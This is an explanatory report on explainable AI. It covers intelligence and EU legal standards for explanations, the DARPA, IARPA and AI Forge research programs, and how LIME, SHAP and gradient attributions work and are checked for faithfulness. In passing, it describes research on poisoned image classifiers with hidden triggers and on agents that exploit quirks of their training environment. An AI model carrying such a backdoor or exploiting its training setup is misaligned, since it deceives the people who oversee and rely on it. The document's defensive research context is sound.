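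This last principle is awkward for anomaly detectors, which are meant to respond to events unlike their training data. A detector should still give an output when an event is unfamiliar, but it may mistake the event for a normal one, as the network that Bouman and Heskes tested did. Phillips and colleagues found little research on how to evaluate knowledge limits.

Meaningfulness and explanation accuracy can also conflict. A list of every weight in an autoencoder would be accurate but useless to a tier 1 analyst with ten minutes for an alert, while a one-line summary would be easier to use but leave out most of the model's process. NIST therefore allows the level of detail to vary with the audience. McMahon wants intelligence agencies to build the NIST principles into their AI tools, which would add the requirement about a system's inner process that Directive 203 mostly lacks.

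### Automated decisions about individuals

Intelligence standards serve the people who receive a report, whereas European law on automated decisions protects the person the decision is about, who usually has no access to the system and may want to contest the result.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. When a company makes such a decision, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes a 2023 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice broadened these rules. The court held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on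 it when deciding whether to enter into or end a contract. By that reasoning, a company may not escape the rules just by having an employee rubber-stamp decisions based on the score.

The 2023 ruling left open how much a company has to explain. The Court of Justice of the EU took up that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on February 27, 2025. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a mobile contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit as insufficient (Court of Justice of the EU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The Court ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

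The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, according to the judgment as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that a company might satisfy the rule by telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. If a company believes the information includes a trade secret, it must submit the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings* (2025).

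The words "actually applied" come close to requiring faithfulness. Attributing the refusal to a short credit history would not meet the standard if the system had relied on something else, even if the customer found the explanation plausible. "Intelligible" is close to NIST's "meaningful". The Court therefore requires explanations to be both accurate and clear.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates another right to an explanation. It covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and hiring. A person can request an explanation if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization that used the AI system must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right also covers decisions a human makes based on an AI system's output,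 but it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for the rest. Since Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, people may not be able to rely on it before December 2027. However, it is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties, so the postponement may not cover it.

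Both laws leave national security to the member states. They also have little bearing on most alerts in a security operations center, because those alerts concern machines rather than people. They are more likely to apply when a bank automatically closes a customer's account after a detector flags a payment.

### What a feature attribution could satisfy

A feature attribution assigns each input a contribution to an output. For the phone contract, it might report that missed payments lowered the customer's score by 40 points and a recent change of address lowered it by 15. That would help with only some of these requirements.

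| Requirement | What it concerns | Could a feature attribution meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 203: quality of sources | Evidence | No |
| Directive 203: information separate from assumptions and judgments | Evidence | No |
| Directive 203: alternatives | Evidence | No |
| NIST: explanation | Evidence or process | Yes |
| NIST: meaningful | Audience | For some audiences |
| NIST: explanation accuracy | Process | Only if it is faithful |
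| NIST: knowledge limits | Process | No |
| GDPR: logic of the decision | Process | In part |
| AI Act: role of the system | The organization's procedure | No |
| AI Act: main elements of the decision | Process and procedure | In part |

The attribution comes closest to meeting the GDPR's requirement. It would show the customer which data mattered, so someone with a missed payment wrongly on file could dispute the error. It would not show the minimum score for a contract or how many points the customer fell short. It would also have to match the procedure "actually applied", but common attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP only approximate a model's behavior.

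Article 86 also covers matters outside the model, such as whether an employee reviewed the score and could have overruled it. No calculation on the model's inputs can reveal this. Attribution methods have a similar difficulty with Directive 203, because they take the inputs as given. An attribution might show that a report of mobile laboratories contributed most to an assessment of Iraq, but not that the source, Curveball, had invented the laboratories.

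An attribution method can score each input's contribution to any output, even when the case is beyond the system's knowledge limits. If the bird program wrongly called an apple a cardinal, the method could still highlight the parts of the picture that contributed most to that answer. Whether people find the result meaningful depends on their work. The power-plant operators whom Dix and colleagues interviewed valued a breakdown by sensor, while analysts in the study by Eriksson and Grov found that attributions explained too little to support a decision.

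### Whether people meet the same standard

Human experts would fail some of these requirements too. Phillips and colleagues reviewed research on how people explain their own judgments and concluded that the explanations are "largely unreliable". As experts gain experience, their skills become more automatic and harder to put into words. Having to make a judgment explicit can also make it worse. For example, people are usually poor at saying whether someone is lying, but they can do better in tasks that draw out the same judgment indirectly. Audiences may also misunderstand experts' explanations. For example, most of the types of explanation that forensic scientists give juries are misleading or easy to confuse.

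The analysts whom Moosmann and colleagues tested fit this pattern, since they were much better at making the right decision than at giving the right reason for it. If an employer accepts the judgment of an experienced analyst who can't fully explain it, it may seem unfair to reject an equally accurate machine for the same failing. Rejecting the machine could also do harm if the explainable alternative made more mistakes. Phillips and colleagues treat human performance as a useful baseline but leave open whether machines should have to exceed it.

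The objection works well against demanding a complete account of a machine's inner process. It is much weaker against Directive 203, which applied to people first. The directive requires analysts to show their sources and assumptions so that others can check them. This requirement does not depend on analysts' ability to observe their own minds, and agencies can also apply it to a report that a machine drafted.

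There are also reasons to require more of machines than of people. An organization can question, retrain or dismiss an analyst who gives bad reasons. It cannot hold software responsible in the same way, so the staff who use the software have to answer for the result and need reasons they can defend. A flaw in a widely used credit model can also affect many more people than one loan officer's mistaken rule of thumb. Finally, a machine's reasons are often easier to test. Engineers can rerun a detector with only the hour changed, but they cannot return an analyst to the same state of mind to repeat a decision with one fact changed.

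How much a machine's inner process matters depends partly on whether anyone can check its conclusion another way. If a detector flags a data transfer, the backup schedule and the destination address can show that the transfer was a backup, however the detector arrived at its score. But no record can show whether a customer who was refused a phone contract would have paid the bills, so the customer can only challenge the data and the rule behind the refusal. If the rule penalized people from certain neighborhoods but the explanation mentioned only missed payments, the customer would challenge the wrong thing.

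## Research programmes from expert systems to DARPA and IARPA

Some early AI programs, called expert systems, could print the exact rules behind a conclusion. They reasoned from if-then rules that programmers wrote with the help of specialists. The best known is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics.

A typical rule, slightly simplified, was that if an organism from the blood was rod-shaped and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and the patient had serious burns, there was weak evidence that the organism was *Pseudomonas*. MYCIN worked backward from possible conclusions. To test for *Pseudomonas*, it looked for rules with that conclusion and checked each condition in turn by applying other rules or asking the doctor. If it asked about burns, the doctor could type "WHY" to see the rule it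 was trying to apply. Once it had reached a conclusion, the doctor could type "HOW" to see the rules that had led there.

This trace was faithful by construction. MYCIN recorded the rules it applied and translated them into English, so nobody had to estimate afterward what had produced the answer. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts and non-experts alike are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. MYCIN could do so, but it never went into routine clinical use.

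### Why a faithful trace could still fail

William Clancey joined the project in January 1975. Within months he had written an essay on why one of its simplest rules was so difficult to understand, as he recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993). The rule was not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to children under 7. MYCIN could print the rule, but the rule did not include its justification, which is that the drug can permanently stain growing teeth. A doctor who knows this might still prescribe tetracycline to a child with a deadly infection that nothing else would cure, while someone who knows only the rule can't tell when to break it. Clancey's 1981 report, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, makes the general point that experts can violate a rule in unusual cases because they can reason about why it exists.

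Wallis and Shortliffe found the same gap in a rule that combined carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside. The rule left out the fact that these antibiotics reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. MYCIN's designers had written the rules for efficiency, so they often left out causes that specialists knew but a novice would need. MYCIN also gave everyone much the same explanation, whatever they wanted to know.

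These omissions became obvious when Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule checked that a patient was over 17 before it considered alcoholism. The condition was meant to stop the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic, but a student reading the trace might conclude that age was evidence about the infection.

A rule-based detector would have the same weakness. "This server sent 50 gigabytes, and the limit is 20" would be a faithful explanation of the backup alert, but an analyst deciding whether to raise the limit needs to know why someone set it at 20. If they based it on the server's traffic before the quarterly backups began, it is out of date. If they chose it because the customer database is 20 gigabytes, it should probably stay.

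Expert systems gave way to learned models mainly because they were expensive to build and failed in situations their rules did not cover. Learned models performed better, but their internal numbers do not correspond to statements that anyone wrote. Someone has to translate a model's calculation into terms people understand, and the translation can be wrong.

### DARPA's plan

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, made the largest attempt to solve this problem. It drew up its Explainable AI program in 2015, called for proposals in August 2016, and funded the research from May 2017 to 2021.

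In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe two intended users. One is an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from a system that searches huge collections of data, and must decide which to cite as evidence and which to pursue. Many of the recommendations are false alarms, and the patterns the system learned may go out of date. The other is an operator who sends autonomous vehicles on missions and has to know when to rely on them.

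Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed six questions that users of existing systems could not answer. The table gives a possible answer to each for the detector that flagged the backup.

| DARPA's question | Possible answer for the backup alert |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | The volume was far above what the network reconstructed. |
| Why not something else? | A transfer of 5 gigabytes would have scored below the threshold. |
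| When do you succeed? | When a transfer is much larger than the server's usual traffic. |
| When do you fail? | When a thief copies the files in many small transfers. |
| When can I trust you? | As a sign that traffic is unusual, but not that it is malicious. |
| How do I correct an error? | Add earlier backups to the training data. |

Only the first two answers are local explanations. The rest describe the detector as a whole.

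Deep explanation, one of three technical strategies DARPA backed, meant changing a neural network, or adding to it, so that it learned features people could recognize. A team led by Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so its system could explain that a picture showed a bicycle because it contained both. Another option was to train a second network to write the explanations, much as a network writes captions for photographs. The second network would not have to identify the features the first had used, so its explanations could be plausible without reflecting how the first network reached its answer.

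The interpretable-models strategy replaced the opaque model with one whose structure people could follow. An early example was the Bayesian rule list, a short series of if-then rules learned from data. A team at the University of Texas at Dallas worked on a family of models that includes decision trees and used it to recognize activities in cooking videos.

Model induction built a simpler approximation of an existing model by experimenting on it from outside, without changing it. LIME, one of the two methods that Eriksson and Grov showed to security analysts, works this way. Charles River Analytics, a research company, systematically added and removed concepts, recorded how a network's output changed, and built a causal model from the results. It tried this on a network that detects pedestrians.

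The plan assumed that the most accurate models were usually the hardest to explain, which other researchers dispute. Its chart of this trade-off was "notional", meaning that it wasn't based on measurements.

Eleven teams developed explainable systems. Five worked on data analysis, three on autonomous systems, and three on both. Gunning had expected each team to cost between $800,000 and $2 million a year. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

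### Five measures of a good explanation

The 2016 plan had five measures of effectiveness. User satisfaction was users' rating of how clear and useful an explanation was. The mental-model measure tested whether they understood the system well enough to predict what it would do. Task performance measured whether the explanation improved their decisions, and trust assessment measured whether they relied on the system when they should. The fifth, correctability, covered finding and fixing the system's errors, and counted only as "extra credit".

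By 2019 "explanation goodness" had replaced correctability among the five main measures that Gunning and Aha list. It meant scoring an explanation against criteria that the psychology team had drawn from earlier research.

Neither list has a separate measure of faithfulness. The mental-model test comes closest, because people with a false idea of how a system works should often predict its behaviour wrongly. But people could also learn to predict the system from experience while ignoring the explanation. Task performance is an even weaker test, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the highlighted punctuation shows.

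The planned experiments were better suited to testing whether explanations were useful. Participants would do a task using three versions of the explainable system: one with its explanations, one without them, and one with only parts of them. A fourth condition would use a leading system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the first two versions would isolate the effect of the explanations, and the fourth condition would show whether people had to accept a worse system to get them.

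### What DARPA got

DARPA had planned to test the teams' systems on common problems in the second phase, but dropped the plan because the managers thought they would learn more by trying many approaches in many fields. The Naval Research Laboratory developed a system for grading the design of each team's user study, including its task, participants and analysis. The grades did not measure whether the explanations worked. Because the teams used different tasks, the program could not establish which of the eleven approaches or three strategies was best.

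The psychology team began with a long survey, the *DARPA XAI Literature Review* (2019). Clancey, who had criticized MYCIN's explanations, was on the team, as he notes in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, and so was advising the developers of their successors. DARPA also wanted a computational model to predict how good and how effective an explanation would be, a goal the program's managers later called "a bridge too far". The team instead produced descriptive models of how an explanation changes a person's understanding of a system, and how that affects performance and trust. Such a model can help researchers decide what to measure, but they still need an experiment to find out whether a given explanation helps.

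The program ran many of these experiments, with about 12,700 participants. Turek reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that about 10,800 of them (85%) took part without supervision, on services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. These participants can show whether an explanation is understandable, but they are a poor substitute for the intelligence analysts the program was meant to serve.

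Turek, who managed the program in its second half, concluded from the studies that people preferred systems that explained their decisions. He also concluded that explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need the help, and that the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were most helpful when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. That last finding is the most promising for analysts, because people who accept wrong outputs are the ones who most need explanations. But Turek does not report the size of any of these effects. The preference for explanations is also weak evidence of their value, since people may like an explanation that misleads them.

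Some projects had clearer results. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system that checks chest images for a collapsed lung and explains its answer by showing similar images from its training data. Radiologists who saw these examples could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the patient's actual condition. This is good evidence that they had learned how the algorithm behaved, but it does not show that they made better diagnoses.

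Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University studied image classifiers that an attacker had poisoned so that a hidden trigger in a picture would cause a wrong answer. Their tool generated altered images that helped a person find and test possible triggers. People using the tool did better than the automated detection systems available in September 2020.

The managers also found evidence against the trade-off they had assumed. They reasoned that training a system to explain itself gives it extra guidance, which can lead it to learn more useful features. Guided Zoom, one of the program's examples of better accuracy, works differently. Developed by a team led by the University of California, Berkeley, it starts with an ordinary classifier's first guesses about an image. It uses an explanation algorithm to find the parts of the image behind each guess, then compares them with the evidence the classifier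 relied on in training. If they do not match, it can change the answer.

| Images | Ordinary network | With Guided Zoom | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% | 15% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% | 11% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% | 11% |

These gains show that explanation methods can help a machine check its own output. They are not evidence that people understood the classifier any better, or that training a network to explain itself would have had the same effect. The managers acknowledged that they did not know in general when explainable techniques would improve performance.

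Another difficulty was that some models may not have had a sound basis for their decisions. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, one team's account of its work in the program, found that many agents that seemed to play games or perform tasks well were extremely brittle and hard to explain. If an agent succeeds by exploiting accidental features of its training environment, an accurate explanation may be a long list of those features, while a short, sensible account of its strategy would be easier to read but false.

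DARPA's managers concluded that there was no universal solution, because different people need different explanations. A doctor, for example, would explain the same diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. MYCIN's critics had raised the same problem in the early 1980s, and in 2021 software that could adapt its explanations to any user was still well beyond the state of the art. The program left a public toolkit of the teams' code, papers and lessons.

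### The questions left open

The program produced many ways to explain why a system made a particular decision, but it did not systematically establish which explanations were faithful. Some teams also worked on explaining why a system had not chosen an alternative. The Raytheon BBN system, for example, was designed to explain why it had rejected other answers.

The Berkeley team also made some progress on correcting errors, with a self-driving system that accepted written advice from its user. Turek reports that this improved safety and raised users' trust well beyond what explanations alone achieved. But a driver can often see that a car is driving badly, whereas an analyst looking at the backup alert has to investigate before knowing whether there is anything to correct.

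The questions about success, failure and trust remained largely unanswered. The radiologists learned to predict one algorithm on one condition, but no team produced a general method for warning users which cases a model would get wrong. Higher trust does not show that users know when to trust a system, because they can trust it more and still be mistaken. The managers thought the field still needed well-established measures of whether an explanation is effective.

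### IARPA's REASON

IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, has tried to help analysts through REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online), a program to develop software that comments on an analyst's draft rather than explaining a model. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) cites the case of the source known as Curveball as a motive. Analysts had discounted or ignored evidence against his story, and nobody told policymakers about the signs that he was making it up.

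According to HSToday, IARPA set developers three tasks. The software has to find relevant evidence that the draft omits, both for and against its conclusions, identify strengths and weaknesses in the reasoning, and turn its findings into comments that help the analyst improve the report. IARPA's *REASON* page compares the software to a grammar checker. It is not supposed to write the report or add to the analyst's workload.

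If an analyst's draft concludes that the 3 a.m. transfer was the quarterly backup, a tool of this kind might cite the backup schedule as support. It might also find a log entry from the previous week in which someone changed the backup's destination, and add a comment that the draft does not consider whether an intruder redirected the data. The analyst could check the entry in the log, and it would hardly matter how the tool had found it.

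The tool's inner workings would matter more if it made no comment. The analyst might conclude that the draft was sound when the tool had failed to search the right log. A record of what the tool had searched would help, but it would not show whether the tool had missed something in those files.

IARPA held a meeting for potential bidders in January 2023, and proposals were due that May. It planned to invest for nearly four years and have an independent team test whether the software led to better reports. The program manager, Steven Rieber, thought REASON had "a very good chance" of succeeding. IARPA's program page now lists the solicitation as closed but includes no winning teams or test results. It is unclear how far the work has progressed, and there is no public evidence that such comments improve analysis.

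The CIA has gone further than REASON was meant to. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the agency has used AI to produce a report with no human involvement. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, expects "AI co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. With REASON, a person makes the argument and software criticizes it. If software writes the report, someone else has to criticize it without having worked through the evidence.

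### DARPA's return to rules

In February 2026 DARPA launched Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA), a program that returns to the logic behind expert systems. According to *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026), the agency thinks that companies usually build systems around a learned model and add logical components afterwards, which leaves the systems with weak safeguards. CLARA is meant to integrate learned models and logical components much more closely.

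*Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) sets a measurable target for explanations. The system must automatically prove its answers from its rules and data, in small, natural steps that a reader can open for more detail, with an expansion of no more than ten at each level. It must also make no more errors than the best existing method. The program is scheduled to run for two years.

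Grosof's main precedent is a 2015 pilot that checked whether banks' transactions complied with a Federal Reserve regulation. The pilot was about 1,000 times as fast as the mostly manual process it was meant to replace and raised about a hundredth as many false alarms. Each answer came with a proof that a compliance officer could read. But banking regulations suit this approach unusually well because they are already written as rules, and no comparable set of rules exists for distinguishing data theft from a backup.

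Adding probabilities makes the logic much harder to compute. A system would need about 2^600 numbers, more than 10^180, to give a probability for every combination of 600 true-or-false statements. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, it needs only 60 × 2^10, or 61,440. If the groups are not actually independent, the system can reach a wrong answer even when every step of its proof is valid.

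Learned components create a similar problem. One of Grosof's examples is DeepProbLog, software that trains neural networks and logical rules together. It can use a network to read two handwritten digits and a rule to add them. The proof shows that 3 plus 5 is 8, but not why the network read the first digit as a 3. In MYCIN, a doctor supplied observations like these. CLARA aims to extend logic into the learned parts as well, which researchers have not yet achieved.

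A proof can also have MYCIN's fault of citing a rule without its justification. Grosof wants people who are not logic experts to be able to follow the proofs and edit the rules, but the metrics he presented cover only the form of the proof and the system's accuracy and speed, not whether users understand the proof. In this respect CLARA is the reverse of the 2017 program, which ran many user studies but did not directly measure faithfulness.

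### AI Forge

DARPA's other new program, *AI Forge* (2026), deals with models that have no such logical structure. It sets out research challenges for universities in interpretability, control and resistance to attack. Its partners are the US National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models.

The interpretability challenges address some of what the earlier program left out. DARPA criticizes many current methods for establishing only that "this feature mattered". It wants testable causal claims about which mechanisms inside a model produce a decision and how those mechanisms will behave under stress. For the backup alert, researchers would have to show how the network had used the hour and correctly predict the score it would give the same transfer at noon.

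The agency also wants software to generate explanations automatically, because experts cannot study every model by hand. It warns that this could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that people trust too much, so it asks for continuous verification alongside the explanations. DARPA had omitted faithfulness from a list of measures it published ten years earlier.

AI agents can now make plans, use other software and store information for later, so an operator may need to know why an agent took a whole series of actions. DARPA wants tools that can trace a failure back to a much earlier step, even without access to the model's internals, and keep verifiable records of what the system did. Such records could show that an agent read a misleading file an hour before it made a mistake. Researchers would still need an experiment, such as rerunning the agent without the file, to show that the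 file caused the mistake.

AI Forge has no findings yet. In late August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the site that hosts the program's forum, listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. Projects last 12 months, and those in the first round were capped at $1.5 million each. *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, a US defense announcement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, describes AI Forge as a $40 million program.

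One of the partners, the renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is also in difficulty. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

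## Feature attribution: how LIME and SHAP work and whether they are faithful

A feature attribution for the backup alert might attribute 0.45 points of the score to the volume of data and 0.35 to the hour. LIME and SHAP are the two best-known methods for calculating these attributions. Both run the model on altered versions of an event and record how the output changes, so they work on almost any model, including a commercial detector whose internals are secret.

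To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the server's detector uses only two inputs, volume and hour, and raises an alert at a score of 0.5. Its scores depend on which inputs are unusual:

| | Ordinary hour | Unusual hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary volume | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Unusual volume | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The backup is unusual in both respects and scores 0.9. Either input alone would have left the score well below the threshold, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

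### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME is based on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near a single case. It approximates the model there with a linear model, which adds up a number for each input, and presents those numbers as the explanation.

LIME begins by making altered copies of the event, each with some of its inputs switched to ordinary values. (For a text it deletes words, and for a photograph it grays out patches.) It runs the detector on every copy and records the score. It then gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original event. The last step is to fit the linear model to the scores, by choosing the numbers that make this sum as small as possible:

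Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

Here f(z) is the detector's score for copy z, g(z) is the linear model's prediction, and π(z) is the copy's weight. LIME also limits how many inputs the linear model can use, which keeps the explanation short.

With two inputs there are only four possible versions of the event. Suppose the original has a weight of 1 and each switched input halves the weight. The best-fitting linear model starts at −0.12, adds 0.53 if the volume is unusual and adds 0.43 if the hour is unusual. LIME would report those two additions as the contributions of the volume and the hour. The linear model predicts 0.84 for the backup, close to the true 0.9. It predicts −0.12 for an ordinary event, far from the true 0.1, but that error has little effect on the fit because an ordinary event is the least like the backup and so has a weight of only 0.25.

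The result depends on the weights. If all four versions had counted equally, the credits would have been 0.45 and 0.35, and nothing in the detector determines which weighting is right. Two runs of LIME can also give different answers, because a real model has too many inputs to try every combination, so LIME draws a random sample (15,000 copies per explanation in some of the inventors' tests). *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook LIME's sources of uncertainty.

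Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME was faithful by using it on models they could already interpret. They trained simple classifiers to sort book and DVD reviews into positive and negative, and limited each to ten words per review, so they knew which words had produced each answer. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to models of that kind, but weaker evidence that it is faithful to the models people need it for, which are too complicated to check in the same way.

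"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, showed that the method can expose a bad model. One classifier sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, and was right on 94% of posts it had not seen. LIME revealed that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", because 99% of the training posts containing that word were about atheism. On websites about the same two subjects, the classifier was right only 57% of the time.

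In another test, LIME's inventors deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Li and colleagues want explanations of anomalies to catch the same kind of fault, in which a detector flags real anomalies because of a meaningless pattern in its data. Snow was an easy case because anyone can see a patch of it. The inventors note that LIME could not explain a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", because no single patch of the picture is responsible.

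### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's weights are a matter of judgment. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) replaced them with a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in earnings when they join. Because that change can depend on who has already joined, the rule averages it over every possible order. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) applies this rule to a model's inputs.

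For the backup there are two orders:

| Order | Credit for volume | Credit for hour |
|---|---|---|
| Volume, then hour | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Hour, then volume | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The general formula for the credit φ of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i, n is the total number of inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. f(S) is the score when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have ordinary values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

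Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive way to assign credit that has three properties. The credits must account for the whole score, as 0.45 and 0.35 account for the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. An input that is missing from the event must get no credit. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its credit must not fall. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee the first and third properties. In the example, LIME's linear model gave the backup a score of 0.84 instead of the original model's 0.9.

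The proof shows that only one rule fits these three conditions, but analysts may need information that no division of credit can provide. Suppose a second detector scores 0.1 for an ordinary event, 0.55 for unusual volume alone, 0.45 for an unusual hour alone and 0.9 for both. SHAP would again give volume 0.45 and the hour 0.35, but at noon the backup would have raised an alert on this detector and not on the first.

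Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. A detector with 92 inputs has 2^92 sets of inputs, or about 5 × 10^27. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, samples some of these sets and fits a linear model to the scores, much as LIME does, but with weights that make the result approach the Shapley values. Faster versions exist for some types of model, such as collections of decision trees. Lundberg and Lee also report user studies in which SHAP matched human intuition better than earlier methods did, but these studies measured plausibility rather than faithfulness.

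### Gradient methods

Developers who can see inside a neural network can calculate attributions directly. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. If the backup detector's score varied smoothly between the four values in the first table, a small reduction in volume would lower the backup's score at a rate of 0.7, and a small shift toward ordinary hours at a rate of 0.6. These rates are sensitivities, so they do not have to add up to the score.

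Some methods multiply the gradient by the input. Another, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline event x̄ to the actual event x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) / ∂xᵢ dα

With an ordinary event as the baseline, this gives 0.45 for volume and 0.35 for the hour, the same as SHAP, although the two methods do not agree in general. Gradient methods are unsuitable for isolation forests, whose scores change in jumps.

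### The choice of reference

SHAP and integrated gradients both compare an event with a reference that someone has to choose. The calculations so far used an ordinary daytime event, which scores 0.1. Suppose the developer instead uses the server's usual traffic at 3 a.m., which has an unusual hour and an ordinary volume, so it scores 0.2. The backup also happened at 3 a.m., so switching its hour to the reference value changes nothing. The volume's attribution is now 0.7 and the hour's is 0, though the alert still scores 0.9.

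Both attributions are correct. One explains why the backup scored higher than a typical event, and the other why it scored higher than typical night-time traffic. An attribution is easy to misread unless the reference appears next to it. An analyst who sees a zero beside the hour may conclude that the detector ignores the time of day, even though the same transfer at noon would have scored only 0.3.

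If the reference were the previous quarter's backup, which had the same volume and hour, both credits would be zero. That would be a useful hint, but anyone who knew to choose that reference would already know about the backup.

The attribution does not include the backup, whichever reference is used, because the backup schedule is not an input to the model. A theft of the same size at the same hour would produce exactly the same credits. The attribution can still direct the analyst to the volume, and from there to whoever runs the server.

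The reference causes a further problem when inputs are related. In theory, SHAP replaces an input with values that fit the inputs it has kept, but developers often assume that the inputs are independent because this is much easier to compute. If volume and connection time normally rise together, this assumption creates events such as a server sending 50 gigabytes in two seconds. The problem is especially bad for an anomaly detector, which may give such events high scores because they never happen. The attribution would then partly reflect how the detector treats impossible events.

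### Tests with randomized weights

When the input is an image, developers usually display an attribution as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that get the most credit. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on the model at all. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a faithful map should change a great deal.

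Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, and Guided GradCAM, which builds on it, produced nearly the same maps however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Plain gradients and GradCAM, which highlights broad regions of the image, passed the test because their maps changed.

After the researchers scrambled the top layers, the positive and negative values in the integrated gradients map bore almost no relation to the original ones. But people could still make out the bird in the photograph, because the method multiplies gradients by the input. In the backup example, such a method might likewise highlight a transfer of 50 gigabytes even on a detector with random weights, simply because 50 is a large number.

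In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images. The networks memorized more than 95% of the false labels but did no better than guessing on new images. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, although the network had learned nothing about what a zero looks like. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no model, produced images strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have mistaken them for good explanations.

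*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that these results depend on the images. In a picture with only one object, the maps for trained and random networks may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper instead uses pictures with two objects, only one of which determines the label. On these, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the right object and passed. This weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but it also means that a method can pass or fail depending on the data, so it is hard to certify a method once and then rely on it.

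The test result can also depend on how researchers compare the maps. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that in some cases numerical measures distinguished the trained network from the random one even though the maps looked alike. Researchers still use the test as a minimum standard. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a new image classifier and reports that the maps changed greatly. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but the map can still misrepresent what the network does with the image.

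### Models built to fool LIME and SHAP

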